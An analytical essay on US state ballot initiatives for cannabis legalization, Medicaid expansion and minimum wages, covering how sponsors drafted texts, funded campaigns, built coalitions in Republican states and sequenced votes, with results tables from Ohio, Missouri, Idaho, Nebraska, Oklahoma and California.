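Ohio's Issue 3, in 2015, was an extreme case of writing a law to benefit its funders. A group called ResponsibleOhio proposed the constitutional amendment, which would have legalized both medical and adult-use cannabis. It limited commercial growing to ten sites, which the text identified parcel by parcel, and the investors paying for the campaign controlled those sites. Other people could have applied to open shops or, with a license, grown a few plants at home, but all cannabis sold in the shops would have had to come from the ten growers.

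The arrangement raised money in a state where philanthropists weren't offering any, because investors would pay for the campaign and recover the cost from a protected market. It also gave opponents an argument that worked on people who supported legalization, who could still object to writing a cartel into the constitution.

State officials made that argument for them by writing at the start of the ballot title that the measure "grants a monopoly." When ResponsibleOhio sued, the Ohio Supreme Court ordered changes to other parts of the wording but let the title stand. Legislators also put a competing amendment on the same ballot to stop people from using initiatives to write monopolies into the constitution. Voters narrowly approved the legislature's amendment, and about 64% rejected Issue 3.

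The measure had other weaknesses besides the monopoly created by the reserved sites. It proposed going straight to adult-use sales in a state without a medical program, and it was on the ballot in an odd-numbered year, when fewer young people vote. But only the monopoly was entirely the sponsors' choice.

Eight years later, Ohioans approved adult-use cannabis with 57% of the vote. Cannabis companies again paid for most of the campaign, but the 2023 text favored them much less. It named no sites and left licensing to a state agency. Existing medical operators would receive the first licenses, and applicants harmed by past enforcement would get preference for later ones. Each adult could grow six plants at home, up to 12 per household. Revenue from a 10% tax would go to a jobs program, addiction services and towns with cannabis shops.

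The companies still gained a valuable head start in a new market, but they no longer asked voters to guarantee that nobody could compete with them. The 2023 sponsors also chose a statute, which needed fewer signatures but left legislators free to rewrite it. By then, public opinion had moved toward legalization and Ohio had opened medical dispensaries, so the better draft explains only part of the improvement.

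### Text that passed from state to state

The Medicaid amendments in Oklahoma and Missouri, which passed five weeks apart in 2020, show how much drafters could reuse. Both cover adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty level. (Federal rules ignore a small part of a person's income, which makes the effective limit 138%.) Their most important clause is almost the same:

| | Oklahoma | Missouri |
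|---|---|---|
| Ban on extra conditions | "No greater or additional burdens or restrictions on eligibility or enrollment" than for others on Medicaid | The same 11 words, followed by "standards, methodologies, or practices" |
| Deadline for filing the plan with the federal government | 90 days after approval | March 1, 2021 |
| Agency responsible | Oklahoma Health Care Authority | Department of Social Services and its MO HealthNet Division |
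| Place in the constitution | A new article | A new section of an existing article |

The Oklahoma wording comes from the Oklahoma Senate (2022), and Missouri's from FindLaw's *Missouri Constitution of 1945 Art. IV, § 36(c)*. The Tonkawa News gave Oklahoma's filing deadline and said the ban would rule out work, school or community service requirements.

Under the ban, a state may impose a new condition on people covered by the expansion only if it imposes the same one on everyone else in Medicaid, including children and people with disabilities, which few politicians would want to do. A list of forbidden conditions would have let legislators invent one that the drafters had missed. Legislators evidently thought the clause was binding, because Missouri's House passed a proposal in 2026 to delete it so that the state could introduce work requirements, as MultiState reported.

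Other clauses guarded against officials complying slowly or only on paper. Fixed deadlines were meant to prevent the kind of delay Maine's governor had caused, and Missouri's text required the state to "take all actions necessary to maximize federal financial participation." It also tied every reference to federal or state law to the version in force on January 1, 2019, so that legislators couldn't narrow the expansion by redefining a term elsewhere.

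State law forced some of the differences. Drafters had to name the right agency, or officials could dispute who was responsible. Missouri's constitution also bars initiatives from spending money unless they raise new revenue, so sponsors who didn't want a tax had to leave funding out. Opponents sued anyway, and a judge ruled that the initiative didn't fund anything, according to iiab.live's *2020 Missouri Amendment 2*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The ruling kept the measure on the ballot, but legislators later cited the lack of funding as a reason not to carry it out.

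Colorado's cannabis sponsors faced a similar limit, because new state taxes there need a separate public vote. In Amendment 64 they could promise $40 million for school construction but couldn't impose the taxes to pay for it, and the state's attorney general called the revenue "speculative." A year later, 65% of voters approved the taxes.

### What polls remove

Polls measure how many voters like a provision, which can be a poor guide to how much the provision matters. Even in states with legal adult-use cannabis, only about 10% of people who use the drug grow their own, according to *Home Cannabis Cultivation* (Okey, Glodosky and Watson, 2025), a brief from Washington's cannabis regulator. A clause that protects so few people can lose votes and will rarely win many.

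The campaign for Initiative 502 had promised to stop treating adults who used cannabis as criminals, but growing it without a medical authorization remained a felony in Washington. This omission was serious for the estimated 7% of users who grew it anyway. *People are again attempting to legalize homegrown marijuana in Washington* (Ford, 2026) reported that police were five times as likely to arrest Black residents as white residents for this offense between 2013 and 2019.

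Holcomb came to think the home-growing ban was probably more problematic than the driving limit, the other of her two biggest compromises. She told Day in 2017 that the ban hurt patients most, because to grow without risking arrest they had to put their names in a state database while the federal government still considered them criminals. (According to the regulator's brief, patients with a medical authorization may grow up to four plants without registering.) She wanted the state to let every adult grow a few plants.

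Provisions left out of a compromise can be hard to add later, though supporters often assume they can return for them. In January 2026, Washington legislators were considering a home-growing bill for the 11th year since legalization. Police and city governments opposed it. Critics also argued that people who grew their own cannabis wouldn't pay the state's 37% tax, an objection that hadn't existed before Initiative 502 passed.

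## How the campaigns built majorities

Medicaid campaigns won in Republican states by presenting expansion as a practical question instead of a Democratic policy. They got hospitals and other groups with money at stake to pay for that message, and looked for advocates conservatives trusted. Missouri's 2020 campaign is the best documented, and Idaho's 2018 campaign won the largest share of the vote.

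Much of what is known about how Missouri's campaign worked internally comes from Roncaglione and colleagues, who interviewed 29 people and read the campaign's internal documents. Missouri Foundation for Health, which had promoted expansion for years, commissioned their evaluation, and central participants reviewed it before publication. The interviewees were frank about their disagreements, but all belonged to the campaign or its coalition.

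### Missouri's coalition

Supporters had been discussing an initiative since fall 2017, and by March 2019 they had a favorable poll, a funder and a committee. They filed the amendment in May. Grassroots groups began collecting signatures in June, three months before paid canvassers started. The early start helped because the pandemic stopped all in-person campaigning in March 2020, just as the campaign reached its signature goal. The campaign submitted 341,440 signatures, of which member groups of the Missouri Organizing and Voter Engagement Collaborative (MOVE) had gathered 104,653, or 31%.

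Hospitals and other health care groups were the largest funders of Missouri's 2020 Medicaid expansion campaign. The state hospital association and its political committee together gave about $3.9 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 2, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (August 2020)*. The North Fund, a national nonprofit, was the largest single donor, at $2.7 million. Reports through early September 2020 put the supporters' total at $10.8 million and the opponents' at $463,344, a ratio of 23 to one.

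The $250,000 price of a seat on the finance committee caused resentment. Grassroots groups could contribute organizing work instead of cash, but one interviewee said the sum "might have been your last year's budget" for most of them. The committee was supposed to decide by consensus, but the biggest donors wanted influence to match their contributions, and this sometimes slowed decisions. Selling seats does not ensure a win either, since Montana's Medicaid campaign also required a contribution from its main decision makers and lost in 2018.

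In all, 313 businesses, unions, churches, health groups and other organizations endorsed the amendment, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the state NAACP. Opponents said expansion would pay for abortions, and the Catholic Church's endorsement helped counter that claim. Participants thought conservative endorsers made Republican voters more comfortable voting yes and kept some potential opponents quiet. Some legislators threatened to drop their support for an organization's other causes if it backed the campaign. The Missouri Farm Bureau opposed the measure, arguing that more money for Medicaid would not fix what was bankrupting rural hospitals.

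In late May, Governor Mike Parson, who opposed expansion, moved the vote from November to the August 4 primary. He said the state would need the extra time to prepare financially, the Southeast Missourian reported. His Democratic rival's campaign said he wanted a smaller turnout. The change left the campaign three fewer months to prepare, but it may also have produced a friendlier electorate, since August had neither a presidential contest nor a major Republican primary to draw conservative voters.

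### The message and the target

The campaign aimed for 53% of the vote. It planned to keep likely voters whose support was weak, persuade some who were undecided or mildly opposed, and turn out supporters who might otherwise stay home. It initially focused on Black voters, people under 35 and white men under 50. It also wanted to assure older white voters that expansion wouldn't affect Medicare, the federal insurance program most of them had or would soon have.

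The campaign spent most of its budget on television, with a burst of advertising in the final month. It also advertised on an ambulance. Its main message was that expansion would bring Missouri's tax money back from Washington, protect jobs and keep rural hospitals open. Many people had seen during the pandemic how easily they could lose their insurance along with a job, but the pandemic had become so partisan that campaigners could raise it only with progressive audiences.

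MOVE's groups had more than 100,000 direct conversations with voters. The campaign couldn't recruit its own volunteers during the pandemic, so it depended on these groups and their existing volunteers.

Opponents concentrated their advertising around Springfield, in the southwest, but Greene County, which includes the city, still approved the amendment with 52% of the vote.

### Who voted yes in Missouri

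The amendment passed with 53.3%, a margin of 83,196 votes. It won in only seven of Missouri's 114 counties and in the city of St. Louis, which belongs to no county. The county figures in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Official Results* (2020) show how much it depended on the cities and their suburbs:

| Area | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city | 65,741 | 8,603 | 88% |
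| Kansas City (part in Jackson County) | 49,455 | 6,950 | 88% |
| St. Louis County | 182,898 | 68,230 | 73% |
| Boone, Clay, Greene, Platte and St. Charles counties, and the rest of Jackson County | 172,290 | 126,821 | 58% |
| The other 107 counties | 206,303 | 382,887 | 35% |

The amendment won St. Louis County by more votes than it won the whole state. But the campaign also needed the votes it got in the 107 counties where it lost. If support there had been below 28% instead of 35%, the amendment would have failed.

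Published figures for the rural vote differ because they are based on different definitions of "rural". Roncaglione and colleagues count 105,307 rural yes votes. Luke Mayville, who helped lead Idaho's campaign, gives more than 200,000, which is close to the total for all the counties that voted no.

The evaluation also estimates that 20% of Republican voters supported the amendment, "a minimum of over 137,291 voters." It doesn't explain the calculation, but subtracting all 535,676 Democratic ballots from its count of 672,967 yes votes gives the same number, which is 20% of the 680,310 Republican ballots. Its count of yes votes is slightly lower than the official total.

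This method assumes that every Democrat voted yes and that every remaining yes vote came from a Republican. Both assumptions are wrong, but the errors partly cancel out. If one Democrat in ten voted no, the Republican share would rise to about 28%. But some voters took a ballot with no party primaries on it. They made up 3% of voters in Boone County, Missouri (*Summary Results Report*, 2020) and 1% in Jefferson County, Missouri (*Election Summary Report*, 2020). If they were 2% statewide and all voted yes, the Republican share would fall by about four points.

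As a stricter check, the official results show that Republicans cast 682,756 votes in their primary for governor, while only 593,491 people voted no on the amendment. Even if every no vote had come from one of these Republicans, about 89,000 of them, or 13%, would not have voted no. A few may have skipped the question, but most must have voted yes.

So 20% is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be lower, even though the evaluation calls 20% a minimum. The estimate is for people who took a Republican ballot, and Missourians can choose either party's. In many rural districts only Republicans run for local office, so some Democrats and independents probably voted in that primary to help choose their local officials.

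### Persuading voters or turning them out

Members of Missouri's campaign disagreed about which voters to spend money on. Some wanted to focus on regular voters who might change their minds. Television reached many of them at a low cost per person, and most of the coalition could repeat the economic message. One interviewee credited the win to the decision "to take any vote they could."

Others thought the amendment might fail without high turnout among people whom campaigns usually neglect, especially Black and poor voters. They wanted to spend more of the budget on direct conversations and personal stories. They also hoped the campaign would leave these communities with more political power after August. Some suspected that institutions in the coalition preferred television because they did not want to change who held power in Missouri. Critics also pointed out that the campaign had produced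 no literature in Spanish and had not polled Hispanic voters, a small group statewide but an important one in Kansas City.

The result gives each side some support. Democratic turnout was 65% higher than in the August 2016 primary, and the increase of roughly 210,000 ballots was more than twice the winning margin. The campaign was not responsible for the whole increase, since St. Louis also had a closely fought Democratic primary for Congress that day. Persuasion also mattered, because the amendment would have lost despite the Democratic turnout if about 42,000 of its estimated 137,000 Republican supporters had voted no.

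The disagreement partly reflected different goals. National groups and consultants wanted to win a single ballot vote. Grassroots groups also wanted to build a lasting multiracial movement, and business groups wanted to win without damaging their relations with lawmakers. A television campaign suited everyone except the grassroots groups, which had the least money on the finance committee.

### National experts and local knowledge

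Missouri's campaigners also argued about how far to rely on outsiders. The Fairness Project had helped win Medicaid votes in other states, while several Missouri partners had never run an initiative. National advisers helped with the initiative's text and messages, and the Fairness Project supplied temporary staff until the campaign could hire its own. One interviewee contrasted this help with "a hodgepodge of leaders that had never done it before in Missouri."

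Local critics replied that "lessons from other states don't necessarily work in Missouri." Grassroots groups had led two successful initiatives there in 2018, but they didn't join the Medicaid effort until that winter, after others had begun planning. They felt consultants took too little time to learn about the state and didn't know when to defer to people who had campaigned there before.

Nebraska's 2018 campaign shows what outsiders can miss. Molly McCleery of Nebraska Appleseed, which led much of the campaign, recalled that local staff objected to a plan to advertise on television in the west of the state because it was harvest season and nobody would be indoors to watch. In *Medicaid Expansion Mobilizes States*, several Nebraskans also complained that paid consultants went over budget and clashed with volunteers. One called FieldWorks, the firm that gathered signatures, "the best nightmare."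 A partner in the firm said it designed its model to coordinate with local groups instead of competing with them.

Nebraska's critics objected mainly to outsiders' role in work inside communities, such as canvassing and choosing where to advertise. They did not reject outside help altogether, since the Fairness Project provided most of their campaign's money. A national group can reuse a legal draft in different states, but it has no particular advantage in local knowledge, such as when western Nebraskans watch television.

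### Idaho's green camper

Idaho's campaign began with a local school tax. Mayville, who had a doctorate in political science and was teaching at Columbia University in New York, had grown up in the northern Idaho town of Sandpoint. In March 2017, he, his childhood friend Garrett Strizich and Garrett's wife, Emily, organized volunteers there to support a $16 million levy. It passed with nearly two-thirds of the vote, and they decided to try the same approach statewide.

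That summer they painted an old Dodge camper bright green, wrote "Medicaid for Idaho" on its sides and drove it to 20 towns. They had no official petition yet, so they handed out markers and invited people to sign the camper. They also asked strangers in parking lots whether they could afford health care. They were looking for people who would lead volunteer teams in their own counties.

Consultants had advised the campaign to raise money for a poll first instead, then use the results to attract large donors, because getting an initiative started would cost at least $1 million. They also worried about the state's district-by-district signature requirements, which meant a campaign had to organize in remote places. "They're talking about where we're from, right?" Mayville said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Luke Mayville and his Medicaid for Idaho campaign*.

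Soon after the official drive began, the organizers had teams in 15 counties. In Bonner County, which includes Sandpoint, more than 200 people carried petitions. Established organizations joined in the last weeks, and the campaign submitted about 75,000 signatures. It needed 56,192.

Mayville later wrote in Commonweal that volunteers did for less than $50,000 what consultants had expected to cost $1 million. That leaves out a lot of other people's money. The Fairness Project spent about $500,000 on collecting signatures, according to Center for Health Journalism's *The ballot revolt to bring Medicaid expansion to Trump country*, which Politico first published in 2018. (This is far more than the $62,000 or so that the group officially contributed to the campaign, perhaps because it paid canvassers directly.)

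Mayville told Politico that more than 1,000 volunteers had gathered about three-quarters of the signatures and the Fairness Project's canvassers the rest. By that count, volunteers collected roughly 56,000, almost exactly the number required. Because some of those signatures would have been invalid, the volunteers would probably have fallen short on their own, though volunteers rarely come so close in a statewide campaign.

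The volunteers' progress attracted richer and more conservative allies. The state hospital association gave $150,000 and the Idaho Medical Association nearly $50,000. Christy Perry, a Republican state representative who had sponsored a failed expansion bill, became a campaign co-chair. Kelly Hall told Daily Kos that the sheriffs' association had argued expansion would reduce drug overdoses and help county budgets. Chobani, a yogurt maker and large employer in Idaho, said expansion would benefit part-time workers.

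Campaigners repeated the message "We're already paying for it." Idahoans paid federal taxes that covered Medicaid expansion in other states, and they paid again when uninsured people went to emergency rooms. Rebecca Schroeder of Reclaim Idaho, which Mayville and his friends founded, explained the argument in *Americans bringing Medicaid expansion to state ballots* (Barna, 2020). The argument persuaded Patrick Rachels, an uninsured computer technician near Sandpoint who called himself a "constitutional conservative Republican." He said expansion was "not a free-for-all" because the money was already going to the federal government.

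The main opponent, the Idaho Freedom Foundation, warned that expansion would cost more than expected, take money from schools and roads, and lead toward a national health system. But the Republican candidate for governor, Brad Little, hadn't ruled out voting yes and promised to respect the result.

Just under 61% of voters approved the measure. Hall has said 62%, which is slightly too high. The measure's success in rural areas was more unusual than its overall margin, as the number of counties it won shows:

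| State and year | Yes vote | Counties won |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2018 | 61% | 35 of 44 |
| Utah, 2018 | 53% | 9 of 29 |
| Nebraska, 2018 | 54% | 8 of 93 |
| Montana, 2018 | 47% | 5 of 56 |
| Oklahoma, 2020 | 50.5% | 7 of 77 |
| Missouri, 2020 | 53% | 7 of 114, plus St. Louis city |

The county counts come from Mayville, except Missouri's, which comes from the official results. Hillary Clinton received 8.7% of the vote in Bear Lake County in 2016, yet a majority there supported expansion two years later.

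Mayville credits the volunteers, who spoke to neighbors, wrote to newspapers and debated politicians on local radio. His account is plausible, but he is not a neutral judge of his own organization. About 70% of Idahoans already supported expansion in a poll that summer, and the opposition was fairly weak. Reclaim Idaho also reports volunteers in a little over 25 counties, so the measure probably won several counties where the group had no network. Volunteers clearly got the measure onto the ballot and persuaded larger organizations to take it seriously, but it is much less certain how many votes they changed.

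### Separating Medicaid from the Democratic Party

Medicaid expansion was part of the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, which many conservatives had spent years opposing. Hall has argued that a ballot measure let Republicans judge the policy apart from their party. In Idaho, she told Daily Kos, some supporters wore "MAGA for Medicaid" hats. They could vote for expansion without deciding they had been wrong about President Trump.

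The number of Republican votes a campaign needed depended on the state. Democrats cast about 44% of the party ballots in Missouri's August primary, so the amendment could pass with support from a fifth of Republicans. Only 12% of Idaho's registered voters were Democrats in 2018, so a majority had to include many Republicans and independents. A message that excited only progressives might have helped in St. Louis, but it would not have helped in most of Idaho.

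Support for Medicaid expansion didn't turn into support for Democrats. Republicans kept a strong hold on elected offices in Idaho, Nebraska and Utah on the same day voters there approved expansion, the Los Angeles Times reported. This probably made the campaigns easier to win, because Republican voters could approve expansion without giving up anything else they wanted.

Hospitals, which stood to gain from Medicaid expansion, helped pay for advertising and gave voters a local reason to support expansion. Voters who disliked Obamacare could still want their nearest hospital to stay open. Sheriffs and employers offered other reasons that didn't depend on admiring the politicians who passed the law.

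It also mattered who was speaking. A conservative might discount a Democrat's promise that expansion would save money but listen to Raymond Weter, a Republican county commissioner in Missouri, who said it would bring back more than $1 billion of the state's taxes each year. A sheriff can talk about overdoses from experience, and a neighbor can describe going without treatment. These speakers may be more convincing, or they may show Republicans that it is acceptable in their community to support the measure. The campaigns used trusted messengers, practical arguments and hospital money together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

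### Nebraska's neighbors

Nebraska's campaign used much the same approach. Organizers named the campaign "Insure the Good Life," after the state's slogan, and talked about affordable care, struggling rural hospitals and helping neighbors. State senator Adam Morfeld, who had brought in the Fairness Project, said the measure could never have won without bipartisan appeal. Nebraska Appleseed trained small charities and churches to collect signatures and tell patients' stories.

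One of those patients, Amanda Gershon, became the public face of the initiative and one of its sponsors. She had once worked two jobs to pay for prescriptions. When she became too ill to work full time, she earned too little to qualify for subsidized insurance, but the state didn't offer her Medicaid. She had never considered herself an activist until she wrote to her local newspaper, which asked her to read the letter at a legislative hearing.

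In rural areas, the campaign looked for people residents already knew, including librarians and local officials. Linda Ohri, a retired nursing professor and campaign volunteer, got help in Boyd County from her cousin Debbie, a school maintenance worker who sat on the county board. Debbie "knew everybody," including people who needed coverage. Campaign manager Meg Mandy asked respected residents to write to small-town papers, which many rural Nebraskans still read and trusted.

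Trusted messengers were not always safe or welcome. Organizers of color met open racism in some rural towns, and a resident warned one Latino organizer that people in the neighborhood had shotguns. Becky Gould, the head of Nebraska Appleseed, later said the coalition should have planned more carefully whom it sent where.

Nebraska's initiative passed with 53.6% of the vote but won in only eight of 93 counties. A Fairness Project poll shortly before the election found Republican women in favor by 13 points. The result supports the view that this approach can win a conservative state, but it weakens the claim that local messengers can win over most rural voters. The messengers may have reduced the losses there, as happened in rural Missouri. Idaho started with more public support and had a volunteer network much larger than a few well-connected residents, so Nebraska isn't a direct test of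 Mayville's explanation either.

### Oklahoma's minimum wage

A minimum wage campaign can't count on the industry support and federal money that helped Medicaid expansion, because employers have to pay the higher wages. Oklahoma allows an unusually close comparison because Amber England worked on both issues there. She managed the state's 2020 Medicaid campaign, which won by about 6,500 votes. She later worked with Raise the Wage Oklahoma, the group behind State Question 832, a 2026 initiative for a $15 minimum wage.

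The Medicaid campaign appealed to people's wish to help family, friends and neighbors, and to save rural hospitals, six of which had closed since 2016. England told Barna that the campaign was "aspirational" and "brought people together."

Supporters of Oklahoma's minimum wage measure submitted nearly 180,000 signatures in July 2024, almost twice the number they needed, according to ABC News' *Oklahoma governor delays vote on minimum wage hike until 2026*. They had hoped for a vote that November, but Governor Kevin Stitt, a vocal critic of the measure, scheduled it for the June 2026 primary. He said this would avoid the roughly $1.8 million cost of a special election.

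The Oklahoma measure would have raised the minimum wage from $7.25 to $12 in 2027 and to $15 by 2029, then increased it with the cost of living. Bloomberg Government's *Oklahoma Voters Reject Measure to Raise State's Minimum Wage* (2026), citing the Economic Policy Institute, reported that more than 350,000 workers would have received raises worth over $783 million in total. That averages about $2,200 per worker. But employers would have had to pay for the raises, and they were much better organized than the workers who would have received them.

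More than 55% of Oklahoma voters rejected SQ 832, after both sides appealed to worries about the cost of living. Opponents said businesses would pass the measure's cost on to customers, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *SQ 832 rejected by voters* (2026). Chad Warmington, president of the State Chamber of Oklahoma, called the result a vote to protect "affordability", as quoted in Carter's *Oklahoma voters reject SQ 832 in decisive vote* (2026), which a conservative research group published. He also argued that competition for workers was already raising pay.

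The date probably hurt the wage campaign, but it can't explain the whole difference, because Oklahomans had also approved Medicaid expansion at a June primary. Employer opposition doesn't usually defeat a wage measure either, even in Republican-leaning states such as Missouri and Alaska. Supporters of a higher wage can often separate it from party politics without help from business.

Oklahoma's measure proposed a larger change than most. Its first step would have raised the minimum wage by 66%, whereas Missouri and Alaska already had minimum wages of about $12 and Florida's 2020 amendment used much smaller steps. Oklahoma's measure would also have covered farm workers, students and part-time employees, according to Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma State Question 832, $15 Minimum Wage Initiative (June 2026)*. Farmers and small businesses, who might have been trusted messengers in a Medicaid campaign,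 therefore had a direct reason to oppose it.

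## The order of states and elections

All three programs ran campaigns where local organizers were ready and the rules allowed a vote, and none seems to have followed a fixed order of states. Early wins made later campaigns easier to start. The Medicaid sequence was the shortest, with eight votes in five years.

### Medicaid expansion, 2017–2022

| Date | State | Type of measure | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
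| November 7, 2017 | Maine | Initiated statute | 59% |
| November 6, 2018 | Idaho | Initiated statute | 61% |
| November 6, 2018 | Nebraska | Initiated statute | 54% |
| November 6, 2018 | Utah | Initiated statute | 53% |
| November 6, 2018 | Montana | Initiated statute | 47% (failed) |
| June 30, 2020 | Oklahoma | Initiated constitutional amendment | 50.5% |
| August 4, 2020 | Missouri | Initiated constitutional amendment | 53% |
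| November 8, 2022 | South Dakota | Initiated constitutional amendment | 56% |

Published vote shares for 2018 differ by a point or two. For example, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Missouri Voters Approve Medicaid Expansion* (2020) gives Montana 45%.

Maine was the first state to expand Medicaid by popular vote. Thirty-one other states had already expanded it through their governments, so the Maine vote mainly tested whether voters would choose the policy themselves. KCUR (2017) repeated an NPR reporter's view that the result "could energize organizers of similar campaigns for 2018," including in Utah.

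Maine's win prompted fewer of those campaigns than the dates suggest. Idaho's organizers had been driving their camper around the state since the summer, and NPR knew of Utah's organizers too early for the Maine result to have inspired them. Montana voted in 2018 because its existing expansion was due to expire the next June. There is clear evidence that Maine prompted the campaign only in Nebraska, where Adam Morfeld emailed the Fairness Project after reading about the vote. In Missouri, the larger organizations considered an initiative that fall and decided against it.

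### What an early win gives the next state

Maine proved that a Medicaid measure could win. In *Nonprofit scores with progressive health ballot measures in red states*, Kelly Hall told Axios that skepticism was "much more diminished" in 2020 and 2022 because people could see what was possible. She had an interest in saying so, but the campaigns' finances fit her account. In 2018, the Fairness Project had to pay for nearly all of Utah's campaign. In 2022, South Dakota's largest hospitals, farmers' unions and businesses joined a campaign that cost several million dollars, and the group gave only about $260,000 of it. Hospitals' attitudes also differed from state to state, so earlier wins may explain only part of this change.

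An early win can also provide data on a policy's costs and effects, but Maine's produced none in time for the 2018 votes because its governor refused to carry out the expansion and coverage began only in 2019. Campaigners had to use figures from states whose legislatures had expanded Medicaid years earlier. Maine's experience was more useful for drafting later measures, because it showed how a hostile governor could delay expansion. Idaho's measure gave the state 90 days to submit its plan to the federal government, according to KFF's *What Does the Outcome of the Midterm Elections Mean for Medicaid Expansion?*, and Oklahoma's set the same deadline two years later.

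Staff also carried experience from state to state, and a state's own organizers could use what they had learned on the next issue.

In the four years after the 2018 elections, Medicaid expansion spread to new states only through ballot measures, though some observers had expected the earlier wins to persuade legislators too. Bloomberg Law's *Medicaid Wave Wins Big on State Ballot Initiatives* quoted Matt Salo, who led the association of state Medicaid directors, as saying after those elections that if expansion looked settled, it would give "a lot more cover to red states." The Commonwealth Fund counted 14 states without expansion in 2019, and Axios counted 11 after the 2022 election. Voters in Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota account for the whole difference.

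Cannabis wins at the ballot made it easier for legislatures to legalize. Eight states had legalized adult-use cannabis by initiative before the first legislature did in 2018, and eight more legislatures followed by 2023. Many of these legislatures were in liberal states without an initiative process. The order was reversed for Medicaid. Most liberal legislatures had expanded it before the ballot program began, and the legislatures that had not were the most opposed.

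The Medicaid ballot program was timed partly in response to Congress. Hall told Axios that her group went on the offensive in the states while federal lawmakers fought over repealing the Affordable Care Act. The group had a strategy, but local events largely decided which state came next. As late as June 2022, supporters in South Dakota had two Medicaid initiatives in progress, one an amendment and one a statute. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *South Dakota's Journey to Medicaid Expansion* (2022) noted that nobody knew what would happen if both passed.

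### Minimum wages, 2016–2026

States were already voting on minimum wage initiatives before the Fairness Project joined the effort. In 2004, Florida and Nevada voters approved higher minimum wages by large margins while also voting for President George W. Bush, according to the Pew Research Center. In 2006, the number of wage initiatives exceeded the previous record of four, set in 1996. Legislatures also became more active, enacting 11 wage increases that year.

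These are the main statewide initiatives since the group's first elections:

| Date | State | Type of measure | Proposed minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Arizona | Statute | $12 by 2020 | Passed, 59% |
| November 2016 | Colorado | Amendment | $12 by 2020 | Passed, 55% |
| November 2016 | Maine | Statute | $12 by 2020 | Passed |
| November 2016 | Washington | Statute | $13.50 by 2020 | Passed, 58% |
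| November 2018 | Arkansas | Statute | $11 by 2021 | Passed, 68% |
| November 2018 | Missouri | Statute | $12 by 2023 | Passed |
| November 2020 | Florida | Amendment | $15 by 2026 | Passed, 60.8% |
| November 2022 | Nebraska | Statute | $15 by 2026 | Passed |
| November 2024 | Alaska | Statute | $15 by 2027 | Passed |
| November 2024 | Missouri | Statute | $15 by 2026 | Passed |
| November 2024 | California | Statute | $18 | Failed, 49.2% |
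| November 2024 | Massachusetts | Statute | $15 for tipped workers, over five years | Failed |
| June 2026 | Oklahoma | Statute | $15 by 2029 | Failed, 44.6% |

The shares for 2016 and 2018 come from the Fairness Project.

A state can expand Medicaid only once, but it can raise its minimum wage as often as voters agree to. Missouri voters approved a $12 minimum wage in 2018 and a $15 one in 2024, and Florida voters passed increases in 2004 and 2020. Wage campaigners could therefore return to states where they already had allies and had won before.

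A run of wins also made the threat of another initiative more credible. In 2018, Massachusetts legislators enacted a $15 minimum wage and paid family leave after a campaign backed by the Fairness Project had collected its signatures. California's legislature had done much the same in 2016, and neither campaign had to pay for an election.

### Cannabis, 1996–2026

The cannabis sequence lasted longest and had two steps, medical and then adult-use. This table lists measures to create either kind of law, with the share voting yes. Unless marked otherwise, each was a citizens' initiative that needed a simple majority to pass.

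| Year | Medical | Adult-use |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | California 56% | – |
| 1998 | Alaska 59%, Nevada 59%, Oregon 55%, Washington 59% | – |
| 1999 | Maine 61% | – |
| 2000 | Colorado 54%, Nevada 65% | – |
| 2002 | – | Arizona 43% |
| 2004 | Montana 62% | Alaska 44% |
| 2006 | South Dakota 48% | Nevada 44% |
| 2008 | Michigan 63% | – |
| 2010 | Arizona 50.1% | California 46.5% |
| 2012 | Arkansas 49%, Massachusetts 63% | Colorado 55%, Oregon 47%, Washington 56% |
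| 2014 | Florida 58% (needed 60%) | Alaska 53%, Oregon 56% |
| 2015 | – | Ohio 36% |
| 2016 | Arkansas 53%, Florida 71%, North Dakota 64% | Arizona 49%, California 57%, Maine 50.3%, Massachusetts 54%, Nevada 54% |
| 2018 | Missouri 66%, Oklahoma 57%, Utah 53% | Michigan 56%, North Dakota 41% |
| 2020 | Mississippi 69%\*, South Dakota 70% | Arizona 60%, Montana 57%, New Jersey 67% (referred), South Dakota 54%\* |
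| 2022 | – | Arkansas 44%, Maryland 67% (referred), Missouri 53%, North Dakota 45%, South Dakota 47% |
| 2023 | – | Ohio 57%, Oklahoma 38% |
| 2024 | Nebraska 71% | Florida 56% (needed 60%), North Dakota 47%, South Dakota 44% |
| 2026 | – | Massachusetts and Idaho: measures to restrict cannabis, both rejected |

\* The state's supreme court later struck down the measure.

Most of the figures come from Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws*. Nevada voted on medical cannabis twice because initiated amendments there must pass at two elections. According to the Marijuana Policy Project, Montana's 2020 adult-use campaign also needed a companion amendment that let lawmakers set a legal age for cannabis.

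### The losses of the 2000s

By the end of 2000, voters in seven states had legalized medical cannabis. Adult-use measures then lost in Arizona, Alaska and Nevada, each with 43% to 44% of the vote. Medical cannabis had won 65% of the vote in Nevada in 2000, which means many voters there accepted the drug for patients but not for all adults.

These campaigns were ahead of public opinion. In Gallup's national polls, support for legalization was 34% in 2003 and 36% in 2005. The three measures won larger shares of the vote than that, probably because campaigners had chosen states where support was relatively high, but none passed.

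Campaigns in those states continued after the defeats. Alaska approved adult-use cannabis in 2014, Nevada in 2016 and Arizona in 2020. Six of the 13 states that have legalized it by initiative had voted down an earlier attempt since 2000. National opinion shifted considerably toward legalization over that period, so these second attempts were easier than the first.

### California's Proposition 19

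Proposition 19 would have made California the first state to legalize adult-use cannabis. Richard Lee took it to the ballot in November 2010, against the major donors' advice to wait for a presidential election year, and spent most of his savings on it.

Supporters eventually raised $4.3 million, against $340,000 for the opponents. Soros gave $1 million of that at the last minute, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. By then his money could pay for advertising, but the measure's text and election date were already fixed. The measure still lost, with 46.5% of the vote.

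The donors had wanted a younger electorate. Turnout can matter, but a small change in the age of voters has a limited effect. If 65% of voters under 30 and 45% of all other voters support a measure, increasing the younger group's share of the electorate from 10% to 16% raises total support from 47% to 48.2%. Proposition 19 needed another 3.5 points, so it would still have failed with a presidential-year electorate like this one.

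The measure's text was probably at least as important. If the 50% of voters who favored legalization in the post-election poll had all voted yes, the result would have been about a tie. A clearer text and a younger electorate together might have produced a narrow win, though these differences are smaller than the poll's margin of error.

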